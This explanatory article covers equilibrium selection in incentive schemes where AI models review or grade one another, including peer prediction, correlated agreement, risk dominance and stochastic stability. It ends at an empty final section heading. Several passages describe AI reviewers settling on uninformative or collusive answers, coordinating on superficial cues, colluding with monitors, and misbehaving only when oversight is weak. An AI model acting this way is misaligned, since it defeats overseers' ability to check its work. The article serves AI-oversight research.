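# Which equilibrium training reaches when an AI incentive scheme has both honest and bad ones

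## What is the problem when a scheme has both an honest and a bad equilibrium?

AI developers increasingly use some models to check, grade or train others. For example, one model may review code another wrote, or several models may answer the same question and earn a reward when their answers match. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a growing number of proposals for safer AI rely on several interacting systems, even if they aren't described that way. Every such arrangement is an *incentive scheme*, a set of rules that fixes who acts, what each participant sees and what reward each receives. Economists call this a mechanism, and AI researchers often call it a protocol.

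People usually defend an incentive scheme by proving that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. The scheme can still fail even if the proof is correct, because the same rules may have another equilibrium in which the participants all give the same uninformative answer or quietly enrich themselves at the designer's expense. *Equilibrium selection* is whatever determines which equilibrium the participants end up playing.

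### The reviewers' game

A small example shows most of the problem. Two AI reviewers assess a piece of code that someone wants to add to a program. The code is equally likely to be good or bad. Neither reviewer observes its quality directly, but each forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each then gives a verdict of "good" or "bad". The designer doesn't know the code's quality either, so it cannot reward reviewers for being correct. Instead, each reviewer gets a reward of 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they differ. Schemes that reward a report by comparing it with other participants' reports are called peer prediction, and this is one of the simplest.

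A *strategy* is a complete plan of action, here a verdict for each impression the reviewer might have. The four possible strategies are to report the impression honestly, always say "good", always say "bad", or report the reverse of the impression. A *best response* to a partner's strategy earns at least as much against it as any other strategy would. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which each is a best response to the rest.

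Two honest reviewers are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree in either case, so each expects to be paid 0.68. Two reviewers who always say "good" agree every time. An honest reviewer agrees with one who always says "good" only when the honest one has a good impression, which is half the time.

| | Partner is honest | Partner always says "good" |
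|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer is honest** | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Reviewer always says "good"** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the reviewer's expected pay and the second is the partner's.

If the partner is honest, honesty earns 0.68 and always saying "good" earns 0.5. Of the two strategies that the table omits, always saying "bad" earns 0.5 and reversing one's impression earns 0.32. Honesty is therefore the best response to honesty, so the top-left cell is an equilibrium. Honesty earns the most because a reviewer's own impression is evidence about the item, and so about what the partner saw. A reviewer with a good impression should think there is a 0.68 probability that the partner has one too.

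Now suppose the partner always says "good". Doing the same earns 1. Honesty earns 0.5, and so does reversing; always saying "bad" earns nothing. The bottom-right cell is an equilibrium as well, and a lone reviewer who turned honest would lose half its pay. (The full game has two more equilibria of this plain kind. Both reviewers can always say "bad", or both can reverse their impressions, which leaves the information intact but in a flipped code.)

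Of the two equilibria in the table, the honest one is far more useful to the designer. Two honest reviewers agree on 68% of items and are both right on 64%, so when they agree, their verdict is right about 94% of the time. When both always say "good", they are right half the time, which the designer could match without reviewers. The designer also pays more for these useless verdicts, 2 per item against an average of 1.36 for honest ones. Measuring the scheme by how often the reviewers agree would hide the problem, because reviewers who always say "good" agree on every item.

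### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

Economists ran into this difficulty in mechanism design, which starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, explains that telling the truth is one equilibrium of an incentive-compatible scheme, but there may be others. A scheme achieves *partial implementation* of a goal if some equilibrium delivers it. *Full implementation* requires every equilibrium to deliver it. In 1977, Eric Maskin, one of the three laureates, gave the first general account of when full implementation is possible.

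Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, illustrates the problem with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants oil if the two care mostly about the present and gas if they care about the future. Alice and Bob know which is the case, but the authority does not. Asking them doesn't help, because Alice prefers gas and Bob prefers oil in both cases, so their answers don't depend on the truth. If the authority tosses a coin when they disagree, it picks the right fuel half the time.

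In Maskin's alternative, Alice chooses "top" or "bottom" and Bob chooses "left" or "right". Top-left gives oil, top-right coal, bottom-left nuclear power and bottom-right gas. When the two care about the present, Bob does better with "left" whatever Alice does, and Alice's best response is "top", which gives oil. When they care about the future, Alice does better with "bottom" whatever Bob does, and Bob's best response is "right", which gives gas. Each case has exactly one equilibrium, the one the authority wants, so the authority doesn't need to predict which equilibrium Alice and Bob will reach.

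Designers cannot always make every equilibrium a good one. Suppose an outcome is the right one in one situation, and in a second situation no participant likes it any less, compared with any alternative, than before. The strategies that produced it in the first situation are then still an equilibrium in the second, because nobody has gained a reason to deviate. A designer who wants a different outcome in the second situation cannot remove that equilibrium. Maskin's theorem shows that a goal can be fully implemented only if it is monotonic, meaning that it still counts the original outcome as right in any such second situation.

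The theorem limits what a scheme can do with reviewers who care only about their pay, because their preferences are the same whether the item is good or bad. If both reviewers knew the item's quality for certain, and the designer had no independent check on it, no scheme could make truthful verdicts the outcome of every equilibrium. The limit is less strict when reviewers have noisy private impressions, because each impression changes what a reviewer expects of its partner. Economists have extended the theory to this kind of private information. The agreement payment in the reviewers' game does not use these differences in expectations to rule out bad equilibria.

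Even where full implementation is possible in principle, the schemes that achieve it can be odd. Maskin showed that monotonicity suffices when there are at least three participants and a further condition limits any one participant's veto power. But Holden, Kartik and Tercieux point out that general results of this kind have relied on devices such as "integer games", which economists find unappealing. In an integer game, the participant who names the largest whole number gets their way. Designers include it because there is no largest whole number, so the contest has no equilibrium. It is hard to know how a training run would turn out under a scheme that includes such a game.

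Partial implementation is much easier to prove, but it does not predict behaviour. It only requires showing that if everyone is already honest, no single participant would stop being honest. This shows that honesty could last once reached, but not how participants would come to be honest. In the reviewers' game, "always good" passes the same test. Similarly, in an election, if all voters believe that a candidate has no chance, few will vote for that candidate, and the belief comes true.

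A proof that a scheme has a good equilibrium does not rule out bad ones, as the double auction shows. In this auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. One equilibrium can achieve as much of the possible gain from trade as any mechanism could. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work by Leininger, Linhart and Radner showing that the auction has infinitely many other equilibria, some of which yield no gain. Game theorists have proposed tests for choosing among equilibria, such as risk dominance, which favours the safer option for a player unsure what the other will do. Each test adds an assumption about the participants that was not part of the equilibrium proof.

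### Empty reports and collusion

An equilibrium is *uninformative* when the reports do not depend on what the participants have seen. "Always good" is an example. It can persist without collusion, even when honest reporting by both reviewers would earn them more. If agreement on "good" paid 0.5 and agreement on "bad" still paid 1, two reviewers who always said "good" would earn 0.5 each, while two honest reviewers would earn 0.51 each. But a reviewer who switched to honesty alone would earn only 0.25.

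In a *collusive* equilibrium, the participants sustain a joint gain at the expense of the designer or of third parties. Robert Wilson found a clear case in 1979 in auctions where bidders compete for shares of a divisible good and all pay the same price per unit. The bidders can split the good among themselves at a very low price without signing an agreement. The arrangement holds because each bidder bids high for any amount up to its expected share, so a rival who tried to take more would have to bid against those offers. The Academy reports the economist Paul Klemperer's view that this kind of tacit collusion has plagued real auctions, including Britain's electricity market.

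The two categories overlap, since under the original payments reviewers who always say "good" also collect more of the designer's money than honest ones. The distinction still matters for fixing a scheme, because participants in an uninformative equilibrium may all be worse off but unable to escape it by changing strategy alone, whereas colluders profit from their equilibrium.

### Reasoning one's way to an equilibrium, and being trained into it

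In textbook game theory, players usually know the rules, think about what the others will do and choose accordingly. An AI model may do something similar. If it can read the payment rule of the reviewers' game, it can work out that it is rewarded for matching its partner's verdict, and then try to guess that verdict.

Training can lead to the same outcome without such reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes small adjustments to a model so that its better-rewarded outputs become more likely. Suppose a large pool of reviewers meet in random pairs. Some are honest, others always say "good", and the mix gradually shifts towards whichever strategy has been earning more. If 90% are honest, honesty earns 0.66 on average and always saying "good" earns 0.55, so the pool drifts towards full honesty. If only half are honest, the figures are 0.59 and 0.75, and the pool drifts the other way. The rules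 are the same in both cases, and no reviewer has to understand them. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium, so the 90% and 50% pools lie in different basins.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) makes a similar distinction between two reasons a model might misrepresent its abilities or aims. The first is strategic awareness, meaning the model understands that it is being evaluated and that its answers will affect how its developers treat it later. The second, which the paper calls evolutionary, does not require this understanding. Overseers retrain or remove models when they detect misconduct, but the misconduct they miss survives, so repeated selection favours models that misbehave only when oversight is weak. Both can produce the same conduct, but evidence that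 a model does not understand a game rules out only the first.

This problem is well known in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning systems are trained together. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists equilibrium selection among the limitations of treating equilibrium as the goal of learning. It also lists the possibility that an equilibrium is worse than some alternative for every agent.

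### A research aim for AI alignment

The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is a research agenda for economists that seeks incentives that "direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria". It is part of the Alignment Project, an international fund run by the institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The agenda's topics include how varied and how stable the equilibria are when an AI chooses what information to reveal, how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and whether the standard definitions of equilibrium fit AI systems. Those definitions consider one independent departure at a time, which may be the wrong test if AI systems can show one another parts of their code or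 reasoning and so commit themselves in ways that people cannot.

Bergemann and colleagues mostly work with partial implementation, which requires only that the behaviour the designer wants be an equilibrium. One of their examples goes further. A weak AI monitor picks the reward schedule for a stronger AI. The monitor has a single best choice, and under that schedule the stronger AI has a single best action, which is the one the human wants. They expect later work to take up full implementation for the general problem, and they think it could help deter collusion among agents.

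## Why do schemes that score AI answers against each other have uninformative equilibria?

The designer of the reviewers' game can only compare one report with another. On a single item, the designer can't tell whether the reviewers agree because they both examined the code or because they would both give the same verdict to any code. Since 2005, researchers have designed payment rules to work around this limit. The later rules pay more for honesty than for uninformative agreement, but no rule that relies on the reports alone can remove every uninformative equilibrium.

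### Paying for agreement or for prediction

Peer prediction relies on each reviewer's impression being a clue to the partner's. In the reviewers' game, a good impression raises the chance that the partner's is also good from 50% to 68%, and a bad one lowers that chance to 32%. If the partner is honest, a payment rule can use this shift to reward honesty.

The reviewers' game uses the simplest rule, *output agreement*. So did the ESP game of 2004, in which pairs of online players earned points for giving an image the same label. Honesty is an equilibrium in the reviewers' game because good and bad code are equally common. If 90% of the code is good instead, a reviewer with a bad impression should think there is a 62% chance that its partner has a good one. The reviewer then does better to say "good" even if the partner is honest, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

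Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 by paying for prediction instead. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes the method. The designer has to know how common each impression is and how closely the reviewers' impressions are related. The method treats each report as a forecast of the partner's report. When 90% of the code is good, a "bad" verdict becomes a forecast that the partner will say "good" with probability 0.62, and a "good" verdict becomes a forecast of 0.78. The designer then scores the forecast against the partner's actual report with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters earn most on average by giving the probabilities they actually believe. One such formula, the Brier rule, pays a forecast of *q* 2*q* − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens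 and 2(1 − *q*) − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if it doesn't.

With an honest partner, a reviewer with a bad impression now expects to earn 0.53 for saying "bad" and 0.47 for saying "good", so honesty is an equilibrium again. But two reviewers who always say "good" earn 0.91 each, while two honest ones average 0.63. In the original game, where good and bad code are equally common, always saying "good" earns 0.80 and honesty averages 0.56.

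*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains that every rule that compares a two-way verdict with one other report has uninformative equilibria, whatever formula it uses. To make honesty an equilibrium, the rule must pay a reviewer more for matching its partner's report than for contradicting it, whether the partner says "good" or "bad". It is then also an equilibrium for everyone to always say "good", or for everyone to always say "bad". At least one of these equilibria pays more than honesty. An honest reviewer sometimes fails to match its partner, so its average pay is below a weighted average of the two payments for matching, while reviewers who always give the better-paid answer collect the larger payment every time.

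### Removing the constant answers

Jurca and Faltings avoid this by comparing each report with several others, which requires at least four participants. A report earns the main payment when all but one of the other reports agree with it. Unanimous agreement earns nothing, and a participant who contradicts an otherwise unanimous group earns a small amount, so always reporting "good" is no longer an equilibrium. The rule suits honest participants because even a good product sometimes disappoints a buyer, so honest reports often include a dissenter.

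With four reviewers, equally common good and bad code, and a main payment of 1, honest reviewers each earn about 0.33 per item, ignoring the small payment for contradicting the group. Reviewers who all say "good" earn nothing. If all four ignore the code and toss fair coins, exactly two of the other three match a given report with probability 3/8, so each reviewer earns 0.375, more than an honest reviewer does. Nobody can do better by switching, because the others' reports are random. The rule therefore removes the constant answers as equilibria but leaves coin tossing, which is also uninformative.

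Jurca and Faltings leave out randomised strategies because they consider them too complex to be likely in practice. That assumption is less safe for language models, which usually generate answers by random sampling. Kong and colleagues include randomised strategies and leave the other equilibria in place, but adjust the scoring rule so that honesty scores higher than any of them. Their result covers verdicts with two options, requires the designer to know the probabilities, and generally requires one impression to be more common than the other.

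### Why some bad equilibria always remain

These schemes always have an uninformative equilibrium. Suppose the reviewers could only use strategies that ignore the code. That smaller game has an equilibrium, as every finite game does if players can randomise. Now let the reviewers use their impressions of the code again. If the others keep to that equilibrium, their reports are unrelated to the code, so a reviewer's impression gives no clue to what they will report, and using it cannot raise the reviewer's score. The equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game.

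The argument works for any payment formula that depends only on the reports. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) credits the general result to Waggoner and Chen in 2014. The mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), where participants forecast one after another, has the same problem. A participant who expects everyone after them to give the same uninformative forecast does best by giving it too.

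Relabelling is a separate problem, which occurs when, for example, both reviewers report the opposite of their impressions. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a designer who doesn't know how common each impression is cannot always make honesty score higher than relabelling.

Suppose 70% of the code at one company is good and 70% at another is bad. Honest reviewers at the first company produce the same pattern of reports as reviewers at the second who reverse their judgments, so any rule that uses only the reports must pay the two groups the same. Likewise, it must pay honest reviewers at the second company the same as reversing reviewers at the first. If honest reviewers earned strictly more than reversing ones at both companies, honest reviewers at the first would earn more than honest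 reviewers at the second, who would in turn earn more than honest reviewers at the first, which is impossible.

A little outside information can help. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that knowing which impression is more common may be enough. In the reviewers' game the two impressions are equally common, so the designer would need other information, such as the true quality of a few items.

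Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as unnatural and risky because it takes so much coordination. This is a good argument about strangers who cannot communicate, but copies of one AI model might find coordination easier. Kong and Schoenebeck accept that relabelling ties with honesty in their own scheme. Each participant gives a report and a forecast of the other reports. The scheme rewards individuals for agreement but rewards the group for disagreement, so participants who collude to agree reduce the group's total. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, honesty earns a strictly higher reward than all except the relabelled ones.

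### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

When there are many items to review, the designer can detect uninformative agreement more directly. Two reviewers who always say "good" agree as often when they judge different items as when they judge the same one. Honest reviewers agree more often on the same item. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a payment rule based on this difference, and the rule is now usually called *correlated agreement*.

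In the simplest version, the designer picks an item that both reviewers judged and adds 1 to their scores if the verdicts match. The designer then picks a second item judged by one reviewer and a third judged by the other, and subtracts 1 if those two verdicts match. The reviewers don't know which items will serve which purpose.

Two honest reviewers in the reviewers' game match on the same item with probability 0.68 and across different items with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. Two reviewers who always say "good" match every time in both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two who toss coins match half the time in both and also earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

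| Expected pay for each reviewer | Partner is honest | Partner reverses | Partner always says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer is honest** | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| **Reviewer reverses** | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| **Reviewer always says "good"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always saying "good" is still an equilibrium. Every strategy scores 0 against a partner that always says "good", so a reviewer neither gains nor loses by switching. But this equilibrium no longer gives higher scores than honesty. If there is even a small chance that the partner is honest, and no chance that it reverses its verdicts, honesty scores higher than a constant answer. Feng and colleagues show that with two possible verdicts, the rule has only three kinds of equilibrium: both reviewers are honest, both reverse their verdicts, or both give uninformative reports.

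The uninformative equilibrium is harder to leave if examining the code takes effort. Suppose the effort of forming an impression lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.05. Two honest reviewers still gain 0.13 each, but a reviewer who switches to honest reporting while its partner always says "good" now loses 0.05.

Dasgupta and Ghosh propose adding some trusted raters who always report honestly and are right more than half the time. If there is any chance that the partner is one of them, the designer can eliminate the uninformative equilibrium, and the rule doesn't depend on which raters are trusted. But this can require much larger payments. If the partner is a trusted rater 10% of the time, with the usual 80% accuracy, and otherwise always says "good", honesty earns 0.018. The designer would have to nearly triple every payment to cover an effort cost of 0.05. Those trusted raters also wouldn't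 remove the reversed equilibrium. If all the other raters reverse their answers, reversing still earns 0.144 and honesty loses 0.144.

Even when honest reporting earns the highest score, the reviewers may not settle on it. Feng and colleagues prove that certain kinds of learner end up either reporting honestly or reversing their reports under correlated agreement. Experiments with people have produced conflicting results on how often participants end up giving uninformative reports.

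### More than two possible answers

Exact matching works less well when some answers are close to each other. If graders mark essays from 1 to 5, one who gives an essay a 1 should think another grader is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. Under the original rule, the two could raise their pay by agreeing to report a 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked for this problem in 325,523 peer assessments, covering 104 questions from 17 online courses. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

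Their version of correlated agreement treats two answers as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The value of each pair of impressions is the probability that the reviewers have them on the same item minus the probability that they have them on different items. In the reviewers' game, this is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for two good or two bad impressions, and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 for each of the two mixed pairs. The rule counts the pairs with positive values as matches, and honest reviewers earn the sum of those values, 0.18. For any one impression, the positive and negative values cancel out. A reviewer who ignores its impressions receives both the positive and negative values, so it earns exactly 0 whatever its partner does.

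Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A rule is *strongly truthful* if honesty by both participants earns strictly more than any other pair of strategies, except that two participants who relabel their answers in the same way may earn as much. It is *informed truthful* if no pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and any pair in which at least one participant ignores its impressions earns strictly less. Correlated agreement is always informed truthful but not always strongly truthful. In an image-labelling task, for example, it may count "ape" and "monkey" as matching, so a participant who calls every ape a monkey would earn as much as an honest one. The designer could not tell from that participant's labels which images showed apes and which showed monkeys, but participants would still have to look at the images to earn that much.

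### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees assume that each participant uses the same strategy for every item. Suppose two reviewers see the items in the same order and agree to say "good" for odd-numbered items and "bad" for even-numbered items. Their answers always match on the same item but only about half the time across different items, so each reviewer earns about 0.5, nearly three times the honest payment. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by shuffling the items separately for each participant.

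Shuffling doesn't help if reviewers coordinate on a feature of the item itself. Suppose both reviewers say "good" when a file has an even number of lines, which is true of half the files and has nothing to do with quality. They again earn 0.5 each, and a reviewer who alone switches to honesty earns nothing. Shnayder and colleagues call such cues *unintended signals*, and give the examples of grading essays by length and labelling images by the colour of the top-left pixel. Honesty is safe only if reviewers can't earn more by reporting such a cue than by reporting the impression the designer wants. This seems a serious limitation for AI reviewers, since models with similar training may respond to the same superficial features. One remedy is to check a random fraction of the reports against the truth, an idea Shnayder and colleagues credit to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown.

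The designer also needs to know the signs of the correlations (which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance), but not the exact probabilities. With enough items, the designer can estimate the signs from the reports, though the guarantee is then approximate. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong if the rule keeps adapting to the reports. Two reviewers see the quality of each item perfectly, and then one starts reversing its verdicts. Under a rule fixed in advance to reward agreement, their shared score falls from 1.25 to 0.75. Under a rule refitted to the new reports, disagreement earns the reward, and the score stays at 1.25.

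### Recent variants

Some recent work extends these rules to other kinds of answer or strengthens the guarantee. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty gives a better spread of possible payments, not only a higher average, which matters for participants who dislike risk. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, applies the same standard to rankings, and intends the rule for conference reviewing and human feedback for language models. The rule pays two participants according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order. Yu proves that it is strongly truthful for strategies that don't depend on how the items are numbered, so the proof doesn't cover an agreement to rank everything in numerical order. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, with a payment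 based on how much one participant's answer helps predict the others'.

Robertson replaces the partner with repeated runs of one AI model, called the worker. This is possible because a model, unlike a person, can answer the same question several times with no memory of its earlier answers. A second participant, the critic, decides which answers count as the same. The worker and critic both try to maximise a shared score.

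In the simpler of two versions, the worker answers a randomly chosen task twice, in separate runs. If the two answers differ, the score is −1. If they match, the worker answers new random tasks until it gives that answer again, and the score is the number of new tasks minus 1. An answer scores well if the worker repeats it on the same task but rarely gives it on others.

A single reviewer from the reviewers' game, with fresh errors on each run, would match itself with probability 0.68 and then need two new tasks on average. Its expected score is 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.36. A worker that always says "good" matches itself on both the old task and the first new one, and scores 0. Robertson proves that an honest worker, paired with the critic that suits it best, gets the highest possible score and is in equilibrium.

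The scheme still has an uninformative equilibrium, in which the worker gives the same answer to everything and the critic counts all answers as the same. The score is then 0, and neither can raise it alone.

Removing the partner also makes the score reward answers that depend reliably on the task, whether or not they are correct. A reviewer that makes the same mistakes on every run, but still says "good" half the time, would score 1, the same as a perfect reviewer. An equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes vary would score 0.36.

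The number of runs is random and averages 3.36 in this example, but the score can vary a great deal between trials when some answers are rare. The proof also requires the worker and the critic to behave the same way throughout, so it may not hold for a model that changes its answers depending on how many times it has already run.

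## What does game theory predict when several equilibria survive?

Game theorists predict which of several equilibria players will reach by making assumptions about how the players think, what they know or how they learn. In some games these assumptions lead to conflicting predictions, but in the reviewers' game most of them lead to the same prediction, that both reviewers will always say "good".

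### The best-paid equilibrium and the safest one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the two best-known criteria for choosing among equilibria in 1988. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a game with two players and two strategies, an equilibrium is *risk dominant* if its strategy has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy.

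The usual illustration is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt stag or hare. It takes both to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone, and catches more of them if the other hunts stag.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

Two hunters are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or if both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant because each hunter gets 10, compared with 6 in the hare equilibrium. But a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 5 from stag and 7 from hare, so the hare equilibrium is risk dominant. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt stag too.

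The case for payoff dominance is that both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium and both know it, so they have nothing to disagree about. But a hunter who accepts this may still doubt that the partner will take the risk, and may suspect that the partner has the same doubt. Risk dominance allows for such doubts, but starting from a 50% chance is arbitrary if the hunters know something about each other. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria conflict, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

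*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game with the same conflict for two language-model agents. Each agent either makes a query, which reduces its payoff by 0.10, or works locally. They earn 0.55 each if both query and 0.35 each if both work locally. An agent that queries alone loses 0.10, while its partner earns 0.50. Querying is payoff dominant, but an agent should query only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to query. Even without the 0.10 reduction, the threshold would be 70%, so working locally would still be risk dominant.

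### The break-even share

The reviewers' game has no such conflict. Two reviewers who always say "good" earn 1 each, and two honest ones earn 0.68, so the first pair does better on payoffs. ("Always bad" also pays 1. The reviewers would need something other than the payoffs, such as a focal point, to choose between the two constant answers.)

A reviewer who alone switches to always saying "good" when both were honest loses 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. One who alone switches to honesty when both always said "good" loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An honest reviewer therefore loses more by being wrong about the partner, so "always good" is also risk dominant.

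The same two losses determine the *break-even share*, the share of honest reviewers at which both strategies earn the same. Suppose a reviewer meets a random partner from a pool in which a share *p* is honest and the rest always say "good". Honesty earns 0.68*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and always saying "good" earns 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*). These are equal when 0.18*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.5/0.68, or about 73.5%. Honesty earns more only above that share.

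When good and bad code are equally common, more accurate reviewers lower the break-even share, but never below 50%. The share is 0.5/*A*, where *A* is the probability that two honest reviewers agree. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, which gives a break-even share of 61%. For reviewers who never make mistakes, it is 50%. Paying for agreement therefore never makes honesty risk dominant in this case, because that would require a break-even share below 50%.

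Changing the payment rule can do more. The break-even share is the loss from leaving the rival equilibrium divided by the sum of the losses from leaving each equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Rival to honesty | Loss from leaving honesty | Loss from leaving the rival | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any match | Always "good" | 0.18 | 0.50 | 73.5% |
| 0.5 for matching on "good", 1 for matching on "bad" | Always "good" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 49% |
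| 0.5 for matching on "good", 1 for matching on "bad" | Always "bad" | 0.01 | 0.50 | 98% |
| Correlated agreement | Always "good" | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |
| Correlated agreement, with an effort cost of 0.05 | Always "good" | 0.13 | 0.05 | 28% |

Halving the payment for agreeing on "good" makes honesty slightly safer than always saying "good", but leaves honesty with almost no protection against "always bad". Correlated agreement, which pays only for agreement beyond chance, protects honesty much better. It makes honesty both payoff dominant and risk dominant against the uninformative equilibrium, even when reviewing takes some effort.

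### Counting errors

Risk dominance concerns a single choice made under uncertainty. In 1993, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separate work by Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion about populations that learn over time. Both assume that players usually move towards whatever strategy is doing well but occasionally make random errors. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as errors become very rare.

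*Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to populations of AI agents and explains how it differs from an ordinary test of stability. The ordinary test adds a few deviating agents once and checks whether the population recovers. A population that passes may still leave its equilibrium eventually, because when errors never stop, many will sometimes occur at once.

One example is a pool of ten reviewers who, in each round, adopt the strategy that earns more against the previous round's mix, except that each has a 5% chance of choosing the other strategy by mistake. If all ten are honest, three errors in the same round reduce the honest share to 70%, which is below the break-even share, and the pool switches to always saying "good". Switching back takes eight errors in the same round. Three or more errors happen about once in 87 rounds, and eight or more about once in 620 million, so the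 pool spends nearly all its time saying "good". As the error rate falls, switches back to honesty become even rarer relative to switches away from it, which makes "always good" the stochastically stable state. In simple two-strategy games like this one, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

This prediction can take a very long time to come true. With an error rate of 1%, the honest pool of ten would last about 8,800 rounds on average. With 100 reviewers and an error rate of 5%, upsetting honesty would take 27 simultaneous errors, and the average wait would be more than two trillion rounds. A large pool that started honest would probably still be honest at the end of any real training run. The theory is most exact when errors are very rare, but the wait is also longest then.

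The result also depends on errors being equally likely in every state. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) cites work by Bergin and Lipman showing that if the error rate can vary from state to state, any of the equilibria could be selected. Suppose the ten reviewers still err 5% of the time when everyone says "good", but only once in 8,000 choices when everyone is honest. The honest pool then lasts over four billion rounds on average, about seven times as long as the "always good" pool. An AI developer using this theory therefore needs to know how often the models err in each state, as well as how they are rewarded.

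### Slight doubts about the payoffs

A third argument for risk dominance doesn't rely on players making errors or learning. It uses a *global game*, in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the theory, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through an investment example by van Damme and Carlsson.

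Two players decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays *θ* if the other player also invests, and *θ* − 1 if not. If both know that *θ* is, say, 0.3, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out. Now suppose that each player has only a private estimate of *θ*, with a small random error.

A player whose estimate is below 0 should stay out whatever the other does. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 should think there is a 50% chance that the other's is lower, in which case the other will stay out. Investing would therefore lose at least 0.5 on average, so this player should stay out too, and so should one whose estimate is slightly higher. Players who understand this know that a partner with a slightly positive estimate will stay out, so they should stay out at estimates a little higher still. The same reasoning can be repeated up to an estimate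 of 0.5, where the expected return exactly offsets the expected loss from a 50% chance of investing alone.

A similar argument starts from estimates above 1, where a player should always invest, and works down to 0.5. The only strategy left is to invest if one's estimate is above 0.5, which is also where investing becomes risk dominant. This holds however small the errors are, as long as there are some.

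In the reviewers' game, suppose that honest reporting earns an extra reward *b*, perhaps because the designer audits some of the items, and that each reviewer has a private estimate of *b*. If *b* is above 0.5, honesty is the best choice whatever the partner does. If *b* is below −0.18, always saying "good" is. Between these values, both equilibria exist. If reviewers think *b* could fall in either outer range, the theory predicts that they will be honest when their estimate is above 0.16 and always say "good" when it is below. It therefore predicts that reviewers will always say "good" when there is no extra reward.

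Crawford objects that this chain of inferences goes far beyond the reasoning that people usually show in experiments. Morris and Shin answer that players could make the same choice with a much simpler rule. When there are many players, each can treat every possible share of others investing as equally likely and choose the best action accordingly. The choice of equilibrium is also less robust in larger games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to games with many players and actions. They found that noisy estimates still leave one outcome, but which outcome it is may depend on fine details of the noise.

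The argument may also fail for AI reviewers because it relies on differences between the players' estimates. Two copies of a model that read the same prompt might form exactly the same estimate of *b*. If each player knows this, neither has reason to worry about a partner with a lower estimate, and both equilibria survive.

### What people do

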